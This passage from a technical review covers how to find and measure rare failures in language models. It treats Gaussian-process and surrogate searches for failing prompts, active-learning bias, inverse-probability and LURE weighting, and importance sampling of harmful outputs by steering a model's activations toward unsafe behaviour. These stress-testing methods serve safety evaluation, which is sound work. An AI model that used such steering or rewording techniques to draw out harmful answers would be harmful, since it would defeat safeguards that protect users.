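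After one verdict $y_1$ on input $x_1$, the prediction $\mu$ and the variance $s^2$ for another input $x$ become

$$\mu_1(x) = \mu(x) + \frac{k(x,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2}\,\big(y_1-\mu(x_1)\big), \qquad s_1^2(x) = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)+\sigma^2},$$

where $k$ is the covariance and $\sigma^2$ allows for noise in the verdicts.

To search for failures, ProEval keeps only the inputs for which

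$$\mu(x) + \beta s(x) \ge \lambda$$

and tests the one with the highest uncertainty. The threshold $\lambda$ defines a failure, and $\beta$ sets how much credit an input gets for being poorly understood. The table works through an invented case. Every prompt starts with a prediction of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09, the noise variance is 0.01, and the target model has just failed on one prompt.

| Candidate | Correlation with the failed prompt | Prediction | Uncertainty | Total if β = 0 | Total if β = 1.5 |
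|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.06 |
| Related prompt | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.04 |
| Unrelated prompt | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and $\beta = 0$, the first two candidates qualify, and ProEval tests the related prompt because its result is harder to predict than the near-copy's. With $\beta = 1.5$, all three qualify and ProEval tests the unrelated prompt. Testing where failures seem likely is called exploitation. Testing where little is known is called exploration, and a larger $\beta$ leads to more of it.

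The totals can exceed 1 because the Gaussian process treats pass-or-fail verdicts as if they were continuous scores. Huang and colleagues accept this because it allows exact updates with simple formulas.

### Searching a fixed pool

Huang and colleagues tested the search on Gemini 2.5 Flash with yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which take several steps of reasoning about general knowledge, and grade-school math problems from GSM8K. Each run was limited to 100 questions. The table compares the Gaussian process with random selection.

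| Questions | Selection | Failure rate | Questions until the first failure | Overall spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Random | 17.3% | 9.3 | 0.59 |
| StrategyQA | Gaussian process | 48.0% | 3.0 | 0.54 |
| GSM8K | Random | 7.0% | 11.7 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | Gaussian process | 30.0% | 4.0 | 0.55 |

The lift was 2.8 on StrategyQA and 4.3 on GSM8K, and variety appeared to fall only slightly. However, the log-determinant score fell from 1.00 to about 0.70 on both sets, and the spread score gives it only half as much weight as topic entropy.

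These figures come from a version that measured similarity with an off-the-shelf embedding model. Another version, which first adjusted the embeddings to fit other models' results, did slightly worse, with failure rates of 46% and 28%. Most of the benefit in this test therefore seems to have come from ordinary similarity between questions.

### Writing new tests by topic

Searching a fixed pool of questions cannot find failures outside it, so ProEval can also show a language model a few questions that the target model will probably fail and ask it to write a new, harder one. The new questions tend to copy the subject matter of the examples, so examples about counting apples lead to more questions about counting apples. To prevent this, a second version also assigns a topic and asks for a question on that topic that requires the same pattern of reasoning.

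It chooses the topic with a standard rule called UCB1, which picks the highest value of

$$\text{failure rate in the topic} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of tests so far and $n$ is the number in that topic. After 100 tests, a topic with 6 failures in 10 tests scores 1.56, and a topic with no failures in 2 tests scores 2.15. The rule picks the second topic because two tests say very little about it.

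The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on questions that Gemini 3 Pro wrote.

| Guidance for the question writer | StrategyQA style | GSM8K style |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| Randomly chosen examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| Examples with predicted failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| Examples with predicted failures, plus a topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

The choice of examples mattered a lot in math, where random examples were no better than none. On general-knowledge questions, assigning a topic removed the advantage over unguided writing and increased the overall spread only from 0.71 to 0.74, near the maximum of 0.75. Results for other target models were more favorable. For example, GPT-5 failed 17.2% of the general-knowledge questions written with examples and a topic, compared with 5.1% of the unguided ones.

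Generated questions can have wrong answer keys. Huang and colleagues solved 80 of them by hand and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, the target model gave the same wrong answer, so the test missed those failures. On two more, the target model was wrong in a different way, and on the last it gave the right answer with flawed reasoning. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is higher than the one they report.

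Some of the questions are faulty, though. In one math problem that the paper prints as a failure, Peter is 40 and in five years will be twice as old as Quinton was three years ago, which makes Quinton 25.5. But Quinton is also half as old as Peter was when Quinton was born, which makes Quinton about 13. No answer satisfies both conditions. A search that rewards failures will favor broken questions like this, so somebody has to check the questions as well as the responses.

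### The safety results are about rates

None of these searches looked for unsafe behavior. Huang and colleagues used their safety datasets only to estimate failure rates. In those tests, the models judged existing text or images rather than producing their own, and a failure meant that a model's verdict differed from the human safety label.

ProEval's results on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, were weak. With a budget of 1% of the items, estimates of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate from a random sample were off by an average of 10.0 percentage points. The two versions of ProEval that relied on similar wording were off by 17.8 and 25.3 points. The version that used other models' results on the same items did better, at 6.7 points, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it too was worse than random sampling (18.1 points against 13.2).

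Other safety datasets gave much better results. On ToxicChat, using other models' results reduced the error for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 6.4 points to 0.2. One possible reason for the difference is that an embedding barely captures the details that determine whether a conversation is unsafe.

### Finding prompts that fail only sometimes

The best evidence on unsafe behavior comes from Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They studied prompts that look safe in a few runs but fail in later ones. They ran 5,694 safety prompts from the AIRBench benchmark through two small models five times each, and then 150 times each in a separate test. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses.

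| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe responses in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with no failure in the first 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

Five runs per prompt estimated the overall rate of unsafe responses almost exactly, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and most of those on which Gemma could. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a well-aligned model may give an unsafe response to a prompt only once in a million attempts, and even 150 runs would almost never catch that.

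Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater trained a surrogate to choose which apparently safe prompts to test further. The surrogate combined many small decision trees and used only each prompt's embedding, 35 simple features of its text, and the verdicts from the first five runs. They scored each prompt with a surrogate trained only on prompts with different intents, so it could not copy the verdict on a reworded version of the same request.

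For Qwen, 201 of the 493 prompts in the top-ranked 10% later failed (40.8%), a lift of 2.54 (95% interval 2.30 to 2.81). Those 201 were 25.4% of all the hidden failures. For Gemma, 40 of the top 561 failed, a lift of 1.87 (95% interval 1.34 to 2.36), and they were 18.7% of the hidden failures. Both results are clearly better than random selection. However, the ranking does not prove safety, because about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top 10%.

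Running the top-ranked Qwen prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 responses, in addition to the 28,470 in the first stage. The same number of extra responses on randomly chosen prompts would have found about 79 hidden failures instead of 201.

Much simpler rules did nearly as well.

| Ranking rule | Lift for Qwen | Lift for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate using embeddings and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |
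| Average similarity to the five closest known failures | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of known failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| Longest prompts first | 0.82 | 1.64 |

On Gemma, the surrogate found 40 hidden failures and the 20-neighbor rule found 39. A developer could therefore start with an embedding model and a list of known failures, and train a surrogate only if the neighbor rule is not good enough. Text features alone gave a lift of 2.48 for Qwen but only 1.12 for Gemma, which suggests that features chosen for one model may not suit another.

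The judge is a weakness because it agreed with one author on only 80.0% of 200 responses (a kappa of 0.60), and about a fifth of the responses it marked as failures looked acceptable to that author. Repeated testing can magnify such mistakes, because a single false alarm in 150 runs is enough to label a safe prompt a "hidden failure." If the judge wrongly flagged a random 1% of safe responses, 78% of completely safe prompts would get at least one flag. Random errors must be much rarer than that, since the judge flagged only 3.8% of Gemma's apparently safe prompts. But its errors may cluster on certain kinds of prompt, in which case the surrogate would partly be predicting the judge's mistakes.

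The study also does not show whether the ranking would work on prompts from ordinary users or in entirely new domains. The ranking seemed to help in a smaller test on 313 prompts from another benchmark, but that test had too few hidden failures to be conclusive. Without a safety instruction, for example, the surrogate's top 28 prompts contained 3 of Qwen's 21 hidden failures, a lift of 1.4.

### Rediscovering familiar failures

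A surrogate ranks inputs by their resemblance to known failures, so it may keep finding new versions of a problem that developers already know about. Finding many versions helps show how far that problem extends, but it doesn't reveal other blind spots.

Parashar and colleagues measured this effect in tests of self-driving software. They searched KITTI, a driving dataset, for road scenes in which the software failed to detect vehicles. The table compares their full method with versions that use only predicted failure or only exploration. Coverage here measures how far apart the failures are.

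| Search | Tests that found a failure | Tests that found a severe failure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure only | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Exploration only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |
| Both | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |

Adding exploration reduced the number of failures found by a quarter but made them much more varied. It also found more of the severe ones, although the numbers are small. In another test, a robot arm had to pick up a can, and each attempt either passed or failed. In that test, the search without exploration did about as well as random selection because it depended heavily on the failures in its starting data.

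For language models, *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule much like UCB1 to divide the budget between questions on new topics and variations on earlier questions. On four models, this search produced 10 to 19 groups of similar failures, while existing benchmarks produced 2 to 6. For Llama 3.1 8B, both approaches gave about 240 grouped failures, but the search spread them over 19 groups and the benchmarks over 4, so the difference does not simply come from finding more failures. Few groups contained failures from both sources.

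Huang, Jiang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the share of exploration and the failure rate, so there is no obvious setting to recommend. All their tests had checkable answers, and failures may be harder to group in open-ended safety tests.

Testers can measure whether a search finds anything new by leaving out the failures they already know. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, excludes exact replays of known failures and counts how many distinct kinds of failing behavior remain. Excluding exact copies would not be enough for a language model, because a tester can reword the same request in many ways.

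Exploration works only if the distance between inputs in the surrogate's description reflects how differently the tested model behaves on them. Parashar and colleagues list this as a limitation, and the insider-trading test in the previous section shows why it matters for language models.

### When other models are a bad guide

Results from other models let a surrogate make useful predictions before anyone tests the target model. But those predictions can be badly wrong if the target model fails on different inputs than the other models do. When Huang and colleagues used pairs of models to predict failure rates on GSM8K, a bad pair produced up to 100 times the error of a good one. The risk is greatest for an unusual target model. For Gemma 3 12B, the estimate based on other models' results was off by 29.8 percentage points, while random sampling was off by 6.3.

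As a safeguard, ProEval groups models that get the same questions wrong on other benchmarks and learns only from the target model's group. If that group has fewer than three other models, ProEval makes no estimate. In 78 tests, it made no estimate 17 times, and the average error fell from 3.9 to 2.7 percentage points, partly because it skipped the hardest cases. Using all the other models gave an average error of 2.8 points and produced an estimate in every test.

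The cause of those errors in estimated rates can also misdirect a search. If only the target model fails on some topic, other models' good results will give that topic a low predicted failure rate, and the search will start elsewhere. Similarly, Parashar and colleagues found that a method assuming every failure in a simulator would also occur in the target system missed some of the target's failures that did not occur in the simulator.

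A surrogate, however, can reveal errors that models share, which a committee's votes cannot. It can do so if someone who does not make the same mistake has correctly graded the other models' responses, since the grades then show that those models failed.

### A lift of 2.5 in the invented pool

Suppose a surrogate achieves a lift of 2.5 in the invented pool, about the same as for Qwen. Its 10,000 top-ranked prompts would then contain 250 of the 1,000 failures, and labeling 500 of those prompts would find 12 or 13 failures. With the same number of labels, random selection from the whole pool would find 5, and uncertainty sampling would find between 11 and 90, depending on how well uncertainty tracks failure.

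The surrogate's effect on blind spots depends on which failures it was trained on. If its lift were the same for all three groups, the chance of missing group B would fall from 0.78 to 0.54. But a random sample of 500 labels would probably contain no examples from group B, so a surrogate trained on it would mostly find more failures from group A.

Such a sample would also contain only about five failures, while Qwen's surrogate had 771 failing prompts in its data and Gemma's had 84. A lift of 2.5 is therefore optimistic here unless results from other models make up for the shortage.

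Exploration can supply the missing examples. Suppose the developers first label one prompt in each of the 200 topics. Half of the prompts in group B's topic are failures, so they have a 50% chance of finding one there. If they do, they can use the surrogate to direct the next 20 labels to that topic, where they would find about 10 more. They would then have documented an unexpected blind spot using 220 labels in total.

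This doesn't work for group C, because its failures are scattered and finding one doesn't help find the others. Correct grades for other models on the same prompts would help, since those models fail on all 50 too. But if the grades came from an AI judge that shared the error, the surrogate would learn to rank those prompts as safe.

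## Sampling bias: what a targeted sample says about the whole

Choosing inputs on which the model seems likely to fail can mislead developers in two ways. They may mistake the failure rate in the sample for the failure rate in the pool, which makes the model look much worse than it is. The selection algorithm may also make confident but wrong predictions in a region where it has no labels, and so never select inputs there, however many labels the developers collect. Weighting the labels can correct the estimated failure rate, but correcting the wrong predictions requires labels from the overlooked region.

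### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* shows how a learner can permanently overlook a region. As in the MIT lecture's toy example, the inputs are points on a line, and the classifier is a threshold that labels everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. Here, though, no threshold classifies every input correctly.

| Group, from left to right | Share of inputs | True labels |
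|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | All negative |
| Second | 5% | All positive |
| Third | 5% | Left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | All positive |

The best threshold lies between the first and second groups. It mislabels only the negative half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of the third group labels that group correctly but mislabels the whole second group, for an error of 5%.

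If the algorithm starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that they all come from the two large groups. A threshold halfway between the negative and positive labels then falls in the third group, near the middle of the line. Margin-based selection labels the input closest to the threshold, so the first pick and every later one come from the third group. The threshold settles in the middle of that group, and the error stays at 5% even with unlimited labels. The algorithm never samples the second group because the classifier labels it negative with high confidence.

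A larger random start helps in this example, since 50 labels would have only a 0.5% chance of missing both small groups. But blind spots can be much smaller than 5% of the pool. Group B makes up 0.05% of the invented pool, and a random start would need about 6,000 labels to have a 95% chance of including one of its failures.

### Keeping every region open

Dasgupta describes a remedy that he and Hsu published in 2008, an algorithm that chooses clusters instead of individual inputs. Before any labeling, it arranges the pool in a tree, with the whole pool at the top and smaller clusters on each branch. At each step it picks a cluster and requests a label for a random member, so the labels give a valid confidence interval for the share of positives in that cluster. If the cluster turns out to be mixed, the algorithm splits it into its branches and keeps the labels, since a random member of a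 cluster is also a random member of its branch. The way a cluster splits must not depend on the labels, or the bias would return.

In the four-group example, the tree first divides the line into halves. One in ten inputs in the left half belongs to the second group, so a random sample of 20 inputs there has an 88% chance of including at least one from that group. Once the sampled labels show that the fourth group is almost pure, the algorithm requests few more there. When the label budget runs out, the algorithm gives each input the majority label of its cluster.

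How well this works depends on how closely the clusters match the labels. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, Dasgupta found that a standard clustering method produced 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for only 12% of the images. Clusters of prompts may match their labels less closely. If group B's topic lay inside a cluster of 10,000 prompts, its 50 failures would be 0.5% of the cluster, and an algorithm that accepts 99% purity could decide not to examine the cluster further.

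Another remedy keeps the usual selection rule but makes the selection partly random. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) describes an algorithm that gives each arriving input a probability $p$ of being sent for labeling. Each labeled example then counts $1/p$ times in training. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this converges on the best available classifier as long as $p$ never falls below some fixed minimum.

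Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive from the four groups, and the algorithm labels everything in the third group but only one input in ten elsewhere. It labels about 5 of the 50 inputs in the second group and counts each of them ten times. The weighted error count is therefore 50 for a threshold in the middle of the third group and 25 for the best threshold, so training moves to the best threshold.

Under the general guarantee, an algorithm with a minimum probability of 0.1 could need up to 200 times as many examples as ordinary training. Setting $p$ according to how much the remaining candidate classifiers differ gives a much better guarantee, and it saved a substantial number of labels in Beygelzimer and colleagues' experiments.

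### Weighting a sample back to the pool

The same weights can correct an estimated failure rate. Suppose the developers in the invented example label random samples of 400 prompts from the 5,000 least certain and 100 from the other 95,000. On average, they find 72 failures among the 400. Nine times out of ten, they find none among the 100. With those counts, the raw failure rate is 18% among the uncertain prompts and 14.4% across all 500 labels, while the true rate in the pool is 1%.

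Let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the model fails on prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the sample $S$ includes that prompt, and let $N$ be the size of the pool. The inverse-probability estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Prompt $i$ enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and adds $\ell_i/\pi_i$ when it does, so on average it adds $\ell_i$. The average of the estimate is therefore the true failure rate.

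Each uncertain prompt has a 400 in 5,000 chance of being selected, so each failure found among them represents 12.5 failing prompts. The 72 failures found there represent 900, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.9%. A failure found among the other prompts represents 950, so finding one raises the estimate to 1.85%. The estimate is correct on average, but it is usually a little low, and about one time in ten it is nearly twice the true rate or higher.

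Weighting cannot correct the estimate for prompts whose $\pi_i$ is zero. If the developers had put all 500 labels into the uncertain prompts, the estimate would be close to 0.9% whether the model failed on 100 of the other prompts or on all 95,000. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that inputs with no chance of selection enter the estimate as if the model had made no errors on them. Any rule that always labels the top-scoring input has this problem. Two easy fixes that Farquhar and colleagues suggest are turning the scores into selection probabilities and picking an input at random some fixed share of the time.

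### LURE weights

The formula above assumes that the developers can calculate each prompt's chance of selection before they start. In active learning, those chances change after every label, and an input that already has a label cannot come up again. Farquhar and colleagues derived weights for this case, called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). If the algorithm labels $M$ inputs from a pool of $N$, and $q_m$ is the probability with which step $m$ chose the input it did, then

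$$\hat r_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{v_1\ell_1+\dots+v_M\ell_M}{M}, \qquad v_m = 1+\left(\frac{u_m}{q_m}-1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m},$$

where $u_m$ is the probability that uniform selection would have given each unlabeled input at step $m$. There are $N-m+1$ such inputs, so $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$. If the algorithm does choose uniformly, $q_m$ equals $u_m$, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. Suppose it will label 10 inputs from a pool of 100. If the first pick was five times as likely as under uniform selection, its weight is 0.27. If it was one-fifth as likely, its weight is 4.6. The weights all approach 1 as the sample grows to include the whole pool, because a complete sample needs no correction.

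These weights do not reliably help with training. Farquhar and colleagues found that they improved linear regression but were useless or even harmful for neural networks. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training labels too closely, which makes its measured error too low, while active selection favors hard inputs, which makes the measured error too high. The weights remove only the second bias, which can leave the network worse off.

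Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation with a kind of network that overfits less and so should have benefited from the weights. Across nine regression datasets, with each experiment repeated 40 times, the weights removed the bias from the estimated error, as the theory predicts, but did not make the trained networks more accurate. Murray and colleagues suspect that the weights add enough random variation to cancel the benefit. A developer training a neural network on targeted labels should therefore not expect weighting to make up for a region with hardly any labels.

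### Dividing the labels between groups

If the aim is a good estimate, 400 labels for the uncertain prompts and 100 for the rest is a poor division. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the best one. When developers split a pool into groups, or strata, and sample at random within each, the estimate has the least variance if the number of labels in stratum $h$ is proportional to

$$N_h\,\sigma_h,$$

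where $N_h$ is the size of the stratum and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes in it. With pass-or-fail outcomes and a failure rate of $p_h$, that is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. A stratum deserves more labels if it is large or if its outcomes are hard to predict.

For the uncertain prompts, the product is $5{,}000 \times 0.384 = 1{,}921$. For the rest, it is $95{,}000 \times 0.032 = 3{,}081$. The best division is therefore 192 labels for the uncertain prompts and 308 for the rest.

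| How the developers use 500 labels | Failures found, on average | Average estimate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 5 | 1.0% | 0.44 |
| 400 uncertain, 100 others | 72 | 1.0% | 0.32 |
| 192 uncertain, 308 others | 35 | 1.0% | 0.22 |
| 500 uncertain, 0 others | 90 | 0.9% | 0.09 |

Random selection would need about 2,000 labels to match the precision of the best division. But with the best division, the developers find half as many failures as they would with 400 labels on the uncertain prompts, so for a fixed number of labels they have to trade off finding failures against estimating precisely.

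The estimate in the last row looks the most precise, but it is only by luck that it comes closest to the true rate in this pool. If 3% of the other prompts failed, the true rate would be 3.75%, and this method would still give 0.9% with the same small standard error.

Neyman's formula is also hard to use in practice because it requires the failure rates that the developers are trying to learn. If they guess that none of the confident prompts fail, the formula assigns no labels to those prompts, so the developers get no data that could correct the guess.

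### What zero failures prove

Finding no failures in 100 random labels is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true failure rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent labels is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

$$\varepsilon_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Random labels, none of them failures | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
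|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

In the invented example, finding no failures in 100 labeled prompts is still consistent with about 2,800 failures among the 95,000 other prompts, enough for 56 blind spots the size of group B. With the estimated 900 failures among the uncertain prompts included, the failure rate in the whole pool could be as high as about 3.7%, so reporting 0.9% without that upper limit would be badly misleading.

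The usual ways of calculating a margin of error miss this. A bootstrap, for instance, repeatedly resamples the developers' existing labels and measures how much the estimate varies. If none of the 100 labels is a failure, no resample can contain one. The bootstrap would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 1.1%, which leaves out most of the uncertainty.

The limit holds only if the labels come from a random sample of the population being studied. A hundred clean labels on prompts chosen for coverage do not meet this condition, and neither do a hundred from last year's users if the developers want to know about this year's. If a model fails on a prompt only occasionally, the limit applies to the average chance of failure per response, not to the number of prompts that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater badly undercounted those prompts by running each one five times.

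The estimate also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge detects only half of all failures, 100 clean verdicts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%, instead of 3%. If it shares the target model's error, as with group C, it detects none of those failures, and its verdicts put no upper limit on their rate. False alarms raise the estimate. A single one among the 100 adds 0.95 percentage points to the weighted estimate, and a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses has a 63% chance of producing at least one. Prompts on which people will never agree cause a similar problem, since the estimate depends on how the developers count them.

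### Active testing on language models

Active testing applies these ideas to measuring a model's average performance with few labels. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used it to evaluate versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive or a forum post is hateful. Their surrogate, which they never retrained, was a language model with a few labeled examples in its prompt. They selected inputs with probability proportional to the target model's expected loss, as estimated using the surrogate, so they more often selected inputs on which the two models disagreed. They then corrected the performance estimate with LURE weights.

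With budgets of up to 400 labels, the squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random selection in the median case, which makes the typical error about 18% smaller. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for a target with 70 billion. The method also worked when the surrogate chose the inputs without any predictions from the target. This saves compute, because developers then have to run the target only on the inputs they label.

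The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate guided the evaluation of an identical target on film reviews. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels in the dataset. They found that 67% of the 136 reviews where the target gave the recorded label a probability below about 5% were mislabeled. When they removed all 136, about 1% of the pool, the method worked again.

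The weights may explain why so few reviews could do so much harm. When the surrogate and target are both confident and agree, the input is very unlikely to be selected, so its weight is very large. If the recorded label is wrong, the measured loss is also large, and that one review can dominate the estimate. The smaller surrogate avoided this problem, perhaps because it was less confident and gave those reviews a higher chance of selection. A real failure that the surrogate shares with the target would have the same effect. It would seldom be sampled, and the estimate would jump when it was.

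Instead of using weights, the surrogate can fill in the missing labels. Berrada and colleagues found that this usually did much worse with their simple surrogates, because the surrogate's mistakes go straight into the estimate. ProEval's poor estimates on DICES illustrate the same risk.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE did not transfer well to models that write out their answers. On four benchmarks, two versions of it did no better than random selection. They attribute this to large weights, which magnify every case where the surrogate is confident and the target is not.

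Their own method uses strata. A surrogate answers each question ten times, and the semantic entropy of its answers decides the stratum: one for questions that always got the same answer and four for increasing levels of entropy. Every question within a stratum has the same chance of selection, so one surprising result cannot receive an extreme weight of its own. To divide the labels, they use

$$m_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}+0.75\right),$$

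where $m_h$ is the number of labels for stratum $h$ and $p_h$ measures how consistent the surrogate's answers in it are. The added 0.75 protects strata in which the surrogate looks certain. Since the square root is never more than 0.5, no question can be more than 1.7 times as likely to be selected as any other, apart from rounding.

| Benchmark | Labels with random selection | Labels with strata, for the same error | Saving |
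|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving was 22.9%. With 70 labels, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with random selection, so the typical error was up to about 15% smaller. On MMLU-Redux, dividing the labels among strata in proportion to their size cut the squared error by 9%. The full method cut it by 16%, and an ideal division based on the target's true results cut it by 17%, so a better division of labels among those strata could add little.

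These savings are useful for anyone paying experts, but the benchmarks all have checkable answers and fairly common errors, so the savings may not carry over to rare misbehavior. If the formula's $p_h$ matched the true failure rates in the invented pool, the added 0.75 would leave only about 35 of the 500 labels for the uncertain prompts. The standard error would be 0.35 points, which is lower than with random selection but well above the 0.22 that the best division achieves.

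### Measuring violations at Pinterest

Pinterest has used inverse-probability weighting every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. It deals with users' posts rather than a language model's responses, but the statistical problem is the same: violations are rare, labels cost money, and the company wants a rate as well as examples.

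The system gives each post a sampling weight of

$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma}+\epsilon),$$

where $C$ is the number of views that day and $s$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the chance of selection above zero for every post that had any views, however safe it looks. A language model labels the selected posts, and the estimate divides by the selection probabilities, so a poor risk score makes the result less precise but does not bias it.

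In three policy areas, samples drawn using the risk score contained 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in an area's violation rate. Language models make this many labels affordable, at about 5% of the cost of human review.

Highly uneven weights can make a large sample behave like a small one. Pinterest therefore monitors the effective sample size,

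$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of label $i$ in the estimate. For the invented sample of 400 and 100, this gives only 111. Taken literally, that is too pessimistic, since the sample estimates the failure rate more precisely than 500 random labels do. The formula ignores where the failures are, and in this sample nearly all of them carry small weights. The low figure is still a fair warning that the estimate depends heavily on 100 of the labels.

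Errors by the labeling model need a separate correction. If the labeler catches a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable posts, the true rate is

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{measured}}-f}{r-f}.$$

Suppose the true rate is 1%, the labeler catches 90% of violations, and it wrongly flags 1% of everything else. The measured rate is then 1.89%, and the formula recovers 1% if the developers use the correct error rates. If they think the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, the formula gives 1.55%. When violations are rare, a small mistake about the false-alarm rate matters more than thousands of extra labels. Pinterest normally leaves this correction out of its main figure and tracks the labeler's error rates against human judgments instead. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labeling quality and shifts in topics cause more of the daily variation than sampling.

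Weighting by views also changes what is measured, because each rule-breaking post counts in proportion to how often it is seen. A language model's developers must likewise choose whether to weight failures by how often users encounter them. The 1% failure rate in the invented pool describes what users experience only if the pool is a random sample of what users ask.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

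The methods so far choose which prompts to label. Rare events also occur among the responses to a single prompt, and direct sampling is impractical for finding many of them. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, there is a 95% chance that 500 runs will produce no harmful answers.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling, which draws responses from a different model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the switch. If $p(x)$ is the target model's probability of producing response $x$, $q(x)$ is the other model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful response, then

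$$P(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

This is inverse-probability weighting again. Suppose the unsafe model gives a harmful answer in 20% of runs, and each such answer is 2,000 times less likely under the target model. Among 500 responses from the unsafe model, about 100 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the target model's estimated rate of harmful answers is $100/500 \times 1/2{,}000$, or 1 in 10,000.

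The unsafe model is the target itself with a change to its internal activations. The change is a multiple of the average difference between the activations for safe and unsafe examples, and it is added while the model writes. If the change is too small, the model gives few harmful answers, but if it is too large, the model gives answers that the target would hardly ever write, which makes the weights erratic. The weight of a response is a product over all its tokens, so small differences build up quickly. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the unsafe model, the whole response is about 17,000 times more likely. One remedy is to let the unsafe model write only the opening and the unmodified target write the rest, since the later tokens then leave the weight unchanged. The method can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token. It searches for the combination of settings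 that should give the least variance.

On five small and medium-sized models, the estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. With 500 responses, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The researchers then reworded each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without trying to trick the model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% under the worst rewording. As in the insider-trading test, testing one wording gives little information about how the model handles the request in general.

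However, estimates for many prompts can support a forecast. If a share $F$ of prompts has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds it is $1-F^n$. When 1% of prompts exceed the threshold, 100 new ones have a 63% chance of including at least one. The researchers estimated $F$ from 30% of their reworded requests and accurately predicted the worst cases in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split puts rewordings of the same requests in both parts.

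The method requires access to the target's weights, so outside testers can't use it on a model available only through a paid service. It also depends on the unsafe model producing the same kinds of harm as the target. If the target has a failure that the unsafe model almost never shows, a few hundred samples will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

### Splitting promising responses

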